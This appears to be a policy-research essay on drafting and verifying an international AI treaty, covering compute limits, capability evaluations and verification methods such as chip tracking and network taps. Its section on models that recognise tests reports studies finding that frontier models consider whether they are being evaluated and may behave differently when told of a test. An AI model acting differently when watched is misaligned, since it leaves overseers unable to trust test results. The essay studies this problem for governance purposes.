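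In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a very large number of tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. It works best in areas like mathematics and coding, where software can check the answer. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts rather than learning from them, which makes it unclear how much should count as training. A model uses about two operations (FLOP) per weight for each fragment of text it writes, and about six for each fragment it learns from. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes a trillion fragments while attempting tasks, then learns from the best tenth. The writing takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the learning takes 6 × 10²². Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training, the developer complies if only the learning counts, but uses 2.6 times the limit if both count. Engineers could defend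 either count, so the treaty has to specify which one applies.

A developer can also focus reinforcement learning on a single skill, so two models trained with the same total compute may differ greatly in the ability a treaty is meant to restrict.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, the company's much larger model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when it was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. If the distilled model processed 10 billion fragments of text, the distillation took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the amount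 at which MIRI's draft first requires approval.

The least compute that produces an ability thus depends on which stronger models a developer can learn from, so anyone estimating it has to state which models they assume are available. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil from. This helps negotiators, because a limit on the leading developers also holds back followers to some extent, even those that haven't signed the agreement. But once a strong model is widely available, a low limit on newcomers' training compute achieves much less than it appears to.

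The last development is the growing use of compute after training. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or thousands of copies can attempt a problem in parallel. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a thousand times as much to write one of a million. None of this compute counts as training, so a model trained well below the limit may be able to do things with a large compute budget that it can't do with a small one. This is a good argument for adding a limit on each site's computing speed, which would restrict the use of models as well as their training. Such a limit would only partly solve the problem, because a rented data centre may lawfully offer a lot of computing speed.

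Compute seems to be the best proxy available to drafters, though all the options are poor. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the alternatives that other researchers have suggested. The number of weights rises and falls with training compute but is harder to monitor. The amount and quality of training data have no standard measure, and a model's design is hard to quantify.

### Turning a test into a legal line

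A capability threshold avoids these problems by going straight to what the model can do. Turning an evaluation into such a threshold takes four decisions:

1. Which tasks stand for the dangerous ability?
2. What tools, time and compute does the model get while it attempts them?
3. How do testers turn the results into a score, and with what margin of error?
4. Where is the line, and what happens if the margin of error straddles it?

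The second decision is easy to overlook. A model's ability grows with the compute it may use, so a score is hard to interpret without a stated compute budget.

The most developed measure of general ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed because nobody could say what ordinary benchmark scores meant in practice. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation. Testers estimate how long an expert needs for each task, run the model on all of them, and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

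chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* the time horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. A treaty that mentions a time horizon must therefore also state a success rate.

The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the update, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

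AI models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results clearly useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. This matters for a clause about AI that automates AI research, because choosing a promising research direction takes that kind of judgement. Models could cross a threshold based on checkable tasks long before they can run a laboratory, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

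Some critics think the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and in real work is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Drafters could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 or more if they assume a benchmark horizon applies to real jobs. The comparison doesn't show that METR measured badly, because staff give models messier work than METR does and Naam's larger numbers are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements.

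### Measuring gets harder as models improve

The time horizon is imprecise, mostly at the top of the range, where a treaty would use it. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting a different but reasonable curve could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon.

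Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where Cotra works, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set a limit of 24 hours, Anthropic's lawyers could have cited this test to argue that the model was under the limit, and a rival's lawyers could have cited it to argue that the model was over.

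Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The uncertainty is therefore a bigger problem for regulators, who need to know a particular model's horizon, than for forecasters, who can work with the trend.

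How much these errors matter depends on how fast models improve. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months, so a treaty would apply its restriction about four months early or late. That seems tolerable, but the full width of the interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 13 months, which is probably too much.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in capability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A clause that permits "one further doubling", for example, would allow a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others.

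A more basic obstacle is that horizons are becoming too long to measure directly, because people have to do the tasks to establish how long they take. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours will become about 270 hours by late 2027 and 2,700 by late 2028. One expert working 40 hours a week would then need 16 months to complete a single task, and models would have improved again by the time the expert finished. Testers can estimate times instead, as METR already does for some long tasks, but a rival government could reasonably refuse to be bound by an estimate. Drafters therefore have to set a capability line at a level where people can still time the tasks, well below the abilities they most fear, or use a different measure for those abilities.

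### Models that recognise a test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) added another complication in December 2026 with its finding that, in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this work. The figure doesn't show that the model acted on this possibility or that 96% of the results are wrong.

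Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a treaty needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. Anthropic did not say how the choices changed, or by how much. The useful property is evaluation invariance, cheema's term for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model can have this property even if it is highly aware of tests. There is some evidence that current models lack it. In a quick and admittedly tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that a related model's measured behaviour changed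 considerably when the prompt mentioned a test.

A treaty therefore shouldn't give good and bad test results equal weight. If a model demonstrates a dangerous skill in a test, it has that skill, whatever it believed at the time. If it doesn't demonstrate the skill, or behaves impeccably, the result is weaker evidence than it used to be. A bad result can reasonably trigger a restriction, but lifting one should require more than a good result, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

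This also complicates an otherwise attractive proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review. They want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, instead of leaving governments to prove that it is dangerous. Companies in many dangerous industries bear this burden. But developers would offer favourable test results as proof, and a model's awareness of being tested casts most doubt on those results. Until someone can measure the effect of that awareness, the burden might be one that no honest developer could meet. Some supporters of a halt would accept that outcome, but they should state it in the agreement's text rather than leave it to the testers.

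MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier AI development. If so, drafters could start with a compute limit, which they can apply now, and use the time before it stops being effective to develop tests good enough to replace it.

### Combining the limits

An example with invented figures shows what drafters gain and lose by combining the two kinds of limit. Suppose a compute limit catches 80% of dangerous models but also 40% of harmless ones, while a test catches 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent.

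| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | 80% | 40% |
| Test alone | 70% | 10% |
| Restrict if either is exceeded | 94% | 46% |
| Restrict only if both are exceeded | 56% | 4% |

Restricting a model if it fails on either count makes sense when the restriction is light, such as a duty to register the model or admit inspectors. A ban that caught nearly half of all harmless models would be very costly, and governments would look for ways out of it. The conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues in effect requires a model to fail on both counts before it is paused. This would be lenient on developers but would miss a small distilled model. Testing a random sample of models below the threshold would cost little and would show how many dangerous models the threshold misses.

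It is optimistic to assume that the compute limit and the general test fail independently. A model distilled from a stronger one for a narrow purpose might stay under the limit and get an unremarkable score on the test, so both checks would miss it. Estimating how often this happens requires data on real models.

Other proposals limit how developers use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having AI companies disclose what they use their compute for, having an auditor confirm it, and then capping the share that goes to research on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by one year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think this would most likely not be enough by itself.

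The advantage of a cap on the share is that nobody needs to know *d* to set it. But a company that triples its chips can also triple its research and stay under the cap. The parties must also agree on what counts as research into capabilities, and MIRI's research ban fails on nearly the same question.

A restriction can also apply to the models that developers use as research assistants. A lag would let them use only models that are at least some number of months old, and a freeze would let them use only models below a set level of ability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap on research compute as about as good as these policies or slightly better, because it slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more effect in the long run. Ignoring politics, elifland and romeo would combine them. They call this a rough judgement that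 might change. For a treaty, the lag deserves more attention than its ranking suggests, because inspectors would need to establish a model's age rather than its ability. However, it slows research only to the extent that AI is doing the research.

| What the treaty limits | When a developer knows if it complies | What weakens the limit over time |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Before training | Better algorithms, distillation, more compute in use |
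| Computing speed of a site | Before building it | Better algorithms, patient owners |
| Measured ability | After at least some training | Tests that have become too easy, models that recognise them |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | While the work is going on | Growth in total compute, disputes over categories |
| Age of the models used in AI research | Before each project | Faster progress between one model and the next |

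On present evidence, the most defensible combination for a first agreement is a compute limit that decides which developers have duties, a limit on computing speed at undeclared sites, and tests that can add restrictions but not remove them. Governments that fear over-regulation more than a dangerous model would want tests to be able to remove restrictions too, and a better science of evaluation might eventually justify that.

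### Experiments that would settle the numbers

To find the least compute that produces an ability, researchers would train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, using the best methods they know, and see at what level the ability first appears. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost only $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million, so for limits that high, governments would have to rely mainly on developers' own records.

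Researchers should build each ladder twice, once with access to the outputs of stronger models and once without, to measure how much distillation lowers the figure. A joint programme would again use a harmless skill, ideally one of similar difficulty.

American and Chinese teams could each try to produce the ability with as little compute as possible. A success would be hard to dispute. If either team produces the ability with 10²³ FLOP and hands over the model, then 10²³ is enough, even if the other side distrusts the team. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better team might have succeeded. The parties should therefore adopt the lower of the two results and expect it to fall.

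Repeating the ladder with new methods gives *d*. If an ability took 3 × 10²³ FLOP last year and takes 10²³ now, *d* is 7.6 months. However, the steps must be close together. If each figure were accurate only to within a factor of two, the true saving could be anywhere from none to twelvefold, and a twelvefold saving would make *d* about three months. A ladder with tenfold gaps is useless for this purpose, and getting a trustworthy rate would take several years of results.

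For capability thresholds, Righetti suggests a randomised trial that compares novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. This would show whether a score predicts harm. The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect that governments want to detect. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5% significance level), detecting a rise in the novices' success rate from 10% to 30% requires about 60 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 200 in each group, and detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, which may be the relevant effect for a biological weapon, requires over 1,100.

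Such a trial might take six months, and at the present rate time horizons would roughly triple in that period. Nobody can run one for every model. A realistic plan is to use an occasional trial to calibrate a quicker test, then apply that test to each new model.

| Experiment | What it settles | How often to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of training runs, with and without distillation | Starting level of a compute limit, and *d* | Every five or six months |
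| The same model with compute budgets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units | The budget that testers must allow | For each major model, and when computing becomes much cheaper |
| Two national teams test one model separately | The margin of error around a capability line | Yearly, and whenever the tasks change |
| Comparison of behaviour in tests and in ordinary use | How much weight a good result deserves | For each major model |
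| Randomised trial with novices | Which score corresponds to real danger | Yearly, or when a new kind of model appears |
| Tests on a random sample of models below the compute limit | How many dangerous models the limit misses | Continuously |

The erosion formula gives the interval for the ladder. Between two reviews, a limit loosens by a factor of 2^(interval/d), so to keep the drift within twofold, the parties must review it at least once every *d*. At the cautious end of Ho and colleagues' range, that is every five months. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions every couple of months. With *d* at eight months, a limit loosens 2.8-fold in a year and 1.2-fold in two months. Diplomats won't meet six times a year to revise a limit, so it would be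 more practical to write a schedule of falling limits into the annex and correct it using the experimental results.

Capability thresholds also need revision, though less predictably. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can make such changes alone, but treaty parties would have to agree on each one, and a party whose best model was just above the old threshold would have a strong incentive to accept evidence for raising it. The parties could reduce that incentive by choosing the experiment, and the formula for converting its result into a new threshold, before anyone has tested the models it will affect.

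## Research needed to check that states comply

Each party has to find out whether the other is keeping to the agreed limit. To do so, it needs to know where the other's chips are, whether undeclared sites exist, what the declared chips compute, and whether banned research continues. Finding the chips comes first, because even perfect monitoring of declared chips proves little if a tenth of a country's chips are undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling chips inspectors already know about than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

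### Where the chips are

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could register every AI chip as it leaves.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace all but roughly a million of the rest, which would still be enough for a thousand hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each.

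Most ideas for following chips after a sale come from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten methods that the American government could introduce within about a year to check who has its chips and what they use them for. One of the cheapest is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message from a server at a known location. Advanced AI chips hold a secret key that identifies them, so a chip can sign its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area down. The estimated cost is under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have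 built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

The method works only while a chip is running and connected, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Determined owners can also distort the timings to some degree. A treaty would also need someone to issue the keys. Beijing would have reason to doubt a check that depends on keys from Nvidia, as would Washington if the keys came from Huawei.

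Another method needs no servers. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owners a day or two to send in those chips. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask for *k* chips, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose 1,000 of a country's million registered chips have gone to a secret site, so *f* is 0.1%. Inspectors would need to request about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of detecting this, and 3,000 H100s cost over $90 million. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, owners outside the United States send the chips to places such as an American embassy, but rival states would have to agree on somewhere else.

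On-site inspections are the established method, but people can fool those too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working copies bearing the maker's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch on a random sample of chips and verify each one's identity using its key.

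Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections, returns and timing as highly effective, but negotiators need to know how often these methods would detect a moved chip. A trial could measure this by having one team move a few hundred registered chips while a second team tries to detect the moves. The trial should also record how often chips that never moved fail the timing test, because under a treaty each of those failures could start a diplomatic dispute.

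### Whether undeclared sites exist

A register covers only chips that somebody has declared or traced. To find the others, states can look for the buildings, which get harder to recognise as they shrink. The details here come from Koopmanschap and Barten:

| H100-class chips at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly, if nobody has tried to hide it |
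| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Unreliably |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Probably not |

The 10,000-chip line comes from one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test sites weren't concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, treats clusters of 10,000 chips as probably fairly easy to find. The disagreement matters for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, since 10,000 hidden chips could exceed it in about eight months.

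Electricity records are another source of evidence because data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, notes that no published study gives the false alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Whether the method is usable may depend on that rate. Suppose a search of a million commercial customers flags 90% of hidden 100-chip sites but also 1% of ordinary businesses. If there are ten hidden sites, the search would flag nine of them and about 10,000 ordinary businesses, so inspectors would have to visit more than 1,100 buildings for each hidden site they found. Researchers running blind searches should therefore measure false alarms as carefully as detections.

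The search for hidden chips may only need to be done once. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the only hidden chips will be those that existed when the treaty began, and those chips will age. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection will be the first part of verification to fail as limits fall, but they don't recommend putting most of the research money into it, because progress may be harder there than on tracking new chips or monitoring known ones. They may be right about the small sites. A funder who wants quick results could start with chip records, since every chip traced to an owner is one fewer to search for.

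### What declared chips compute

An inspector standing in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are doing. The leading method for finding out is to record a cluster's traffic and recompute a random sample of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), specifies the recording equipment in detail. The whole procedure has five steps:

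1. **Record.** Devices called network taps copy everything that passes through the cables between the cluster and the outside world.
2. **Commit.** For each batch of data, the tap computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and from which nobody can practically recover the data. The inspectors receive only the hash, and the owner stores the data.
3. **Sample.** Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them. The owner couldn't have known which ones to prepare, and doctored data wouldn't match its hash.
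4. **Recompute.** In a sealed facility, equipment that both sides trust runs the declared model again on the recorded input.
5. **Compare.** If the new output matches the recorded output, the declared work explains the traffic. Inspectors learn whether it matched and nothing else.

Sampling makes this practical, and the same formula applies as for missing chips. If a share *f* of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check *k* pieces, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With *f* at 1% and *k* at 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

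| Share of work that breaks the rules | Pieces to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the secret run's share of the cluster's work, *f*, and not on how much work the cluster does. But 1% of a huge cluster's work is a lot of computation, and a treaty limits amounts, so drafters have to convert those amounts into shares. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be just under 1% of that, and about 315 checks would catch it with 95% probability. If the owner spread the same run over a year, *f* would fall to 0.08%, but 12 months of checks at the same monthly rate would still find it with the same probability, though it would take longer.

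The formula assumes that checking forbidden work always reveals the violation. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%, and inspectors need twice as many checks to reach 95%. If the comparison can't detect some kind of forbidden work, no number of checks will find it.

#### Honest mismatches

A mismatch can occur without any cheating. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, gives the examples of a cosmic ray flipping a bit and software misjudging an unusual case. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a breach, false alarms will cause the agreement to collapse, but dismissing them all as glitches would give cheats a ready excuse.

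If one honest piece of work in 10,000 fails to match, a batch of 300 checks has a 3% chance of raising a false alarm. A sensible rule is to draw a second batch before accusing a state of cheating. Two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 1,100 cases, while a state cheating on 1% of its work would still fail both batches 90% of the time. The rule works only if innocent errors are independent. One faulty chip could produce errors for weeks, so engineers need to collect innocent mismatches from real clusters and learn what causes them. Cankaya also wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

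#### Equipment both sides trust

The fourth step is hard to carry out because a chip has billions of components, and whoever designed or made it could have hidden something inside. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

Their recording device avoids this problem because it doesn't require the two sides to trust the same processor. Simple glass splitters divide the light in each fibre, so the owner gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors and can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. The inspectors use their equipment to monitor the owner's in the same way. The device generates random numbers by combining numbers from both sides, each of which commits to its own before seeing the other's. The recomputing facility needs more complicated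 machines, so Cankaya proposes running the same check there on separately sourced equipment and comparing the results.

The largest remaining weakness is that a cheater could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. AI chips may round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a check that compares runs has to tolerate small differences, which could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this, and DeepSeek has published software that does so, reportedly with little loss of speed. Finishing this work looks like one of the most useful research priorities.

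Even a perfect match shows only that the owner described the work truthfully. Someone must still decide whether the treaty allows that work, which the Fingerprinting paper does not address. This is partly the same problem as deciding how much of reinforcement learning counts as training.

#### How far the tools have got

Nobody has demonstrated the whole system at scale. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, and a typical data-centre link is some 2,600 times faster. They expect purpose-built equipment to close that gap, with good reason. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that automated stock trading already uses programmable taps on links faster than that, for example at the German stock exchange. (Stock exchanges don't usually have to assume that a foreign government built half the equipment.)

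Two companies have started work on hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which makes the testbed a good model for joint trials. Amodo is confident that AI rules can be verified, but it sells this kind of work, so its view needs support from test results like that team's.

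*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May. Many of the approaches they discussed were not ready to deploy at scale. Participants thought that proving which version of a model is running was within reach of current methods, and it has commercial uses. Obtaining evidence about training, such as how much compute a run used, still needed more research, but a treaty that limits compute would require that evidence.

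Several other methods could replace recomputation or back it up:

- Confidential computing already lets some chips certify what code they are running, but inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and the current versions don't suit the largest models.
- Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical certificates that a computation was done correctly, and they reveal nothing else about it. They have been far slower to produce than the computation itself. Sampling softens this, since the owner would need proofs for only a few hundred pieces.
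- Sensors can measure power use or other physical signals from outside the chips. Their readings are coarse, so they give away less.
- Limits on the speed of cables between groups of chips would make ordinary training impractical. A full set of updates to a model with a trillion weights is about a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second it would take 28 hours to send, and standard training sends updates every few seconds. Training methods that communicate less would weaken this limit.

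Researchers disagree about how much detail inspectors need. Cankaya argues that totals, such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training, reveal too little to catch secret development, and wants evidence that identifies every calculation. *AViD Workshop 2026* argues that coarse data can be an advantage between countries that worry about exposing commercial secrets. Each position makes sense for some clauses. Checking a rule that data centres may run only approved models requires fine detail, while totals might be enough to check a compute limit, provided that sensors can measure them when an owner is trying to deceive inspectors. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

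#### Inside the chip or outside it

Meters built into the chips would measure compute most directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they are meant for debugging and aren't secure against tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. On the earlier estimate, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls as algorithms improve may become unenforceable in about two years, so built-in meters would arrive too late for it. More generally, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, and that they depend on a concentrated chip industry that may not stay concentrated.

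*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. They think states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme would add simple monitoring hardware to existing sites and build one data centre that both sides have checked, where they could examine each other's records confidentially. Much of the apparent disagreement with Ansari arises because Ansari's longest timelines are for new chips, while the Oxford team wants to add equipment to existing ones.

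| Tool | Estimated time and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by response time | About a year; under $1 million for software and up to $12.5 million a year for servers | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Demonstration of the traffic recorder | A small team of engineers for a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Full monitoring of an existing data centre | Targets: weeks or months to install, under 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally under 1% | Cankaya |
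| Rules on data-centre computing that states can verify | Up to five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure meters built into chips | 5.5 to 8 years | Ansari |

### Several checks at once

Since every tool has weaknesses, most researchers want to use several together. If the checks are independent, a violation escapes only when all of them miss it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

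Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that each check catches the violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks that they consider largely independent. One is security features built into the chips, two are monitoring devices that inspectors attach from outside, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If six independent layers each caught only 40% of violations, together they would catch about 95%. No single layer has to be very good, which is encouraging because most of them are still being designed.

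Shared weaknesses can undo much of the benefit of combining checks. Three independent checks that each catch 70% of violations together catch 97%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that a cheating state has found a flaw that disables all three, for instance because the same guards protect all the equipment. If each check otherwise catches 87.5% of violations, each still catches 70% on average when tested separately, but together they catch only about 80%. Adding more checks with the same flaw would not raise that figure above 80%.

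Testing one tool at a time can't show which checks fail together, so testers have to attack the whole system and record which ones do. Planners should also look for weaknesses that several layers share. Taps and sensors both depend on the physical security of the site, and a security service that can frighten one potential whistleblower can probably frighten others. Harack and colleagues also recommend combining tools, but if inspectors examine all the records in one jointly checked data centre, a flaw there would affect every site at once.

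### Whether banned research continues

Monitoring large clusters does little to detect research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight of these chips can perform in under four days. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

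Large experiments are easier to notice than small ones. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers at the frontier eventually need more chips. A secret laboratory could collect promising ideas but would have trouble finding out which ones work at scale.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, sorted by target:

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
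| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Known organisations with the relevant skills | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, restricting chips to approved models |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research out of circulation |

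Five of these options, including researcher education, aren't checks in the usual sense, and the list isn't a finished design. Many of the options have precedents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a precedent may mean little if it has never been used. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any other member state, and none has ever done so.

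Scher lists whistleblowers first among measures against secret projects. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. How well whistleblowing would work depends on the size of the project. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that it is exposed that year is 87% with 200 staff and 18% with 20. As AI does more of the research, smaller teams will be possible, and people a government has picked for loyalty are probably less likely to report.

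The highest-ranked measure for known organisations is AI that reads code and experiment records and reports only possible violations. It is cheap, and inspectors never see the code. But someone must confirm that the AI reviews all the code and records and that nobody can fool it. Researchers could test this soon by planting examples of banned work in a large body of ordinary code and counting how many the AI finds and how many false alarms it raises. The test requires a definition of banned work, which MIRI's draft treaty doesn't yet provide.

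Even imperfect enforcement of a research ban could be useful. Scher guesses that a legal ban with real penalties would cut the world's frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its former level. If the true figure is 10% and progress slows in proportion, the compute needed for a given ability would halve every 80 months instead of every 8, and the compute limit that lasts two years would last 20. Both assumptions are shaky. Scher calls the guess speculative, and a government determined to cheat could keep its own project at full strength while everyone else's shrank. A ban could therefore slow general progress a lot, but it would offer much less protection against a rival state.

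### How much certainty is enough

No verification system will catch every violation, so the parties need a standard for what is good enough. The usual standard in arms control dates from the 1988 American debate over a missile treaty. The negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if it misses small violations.

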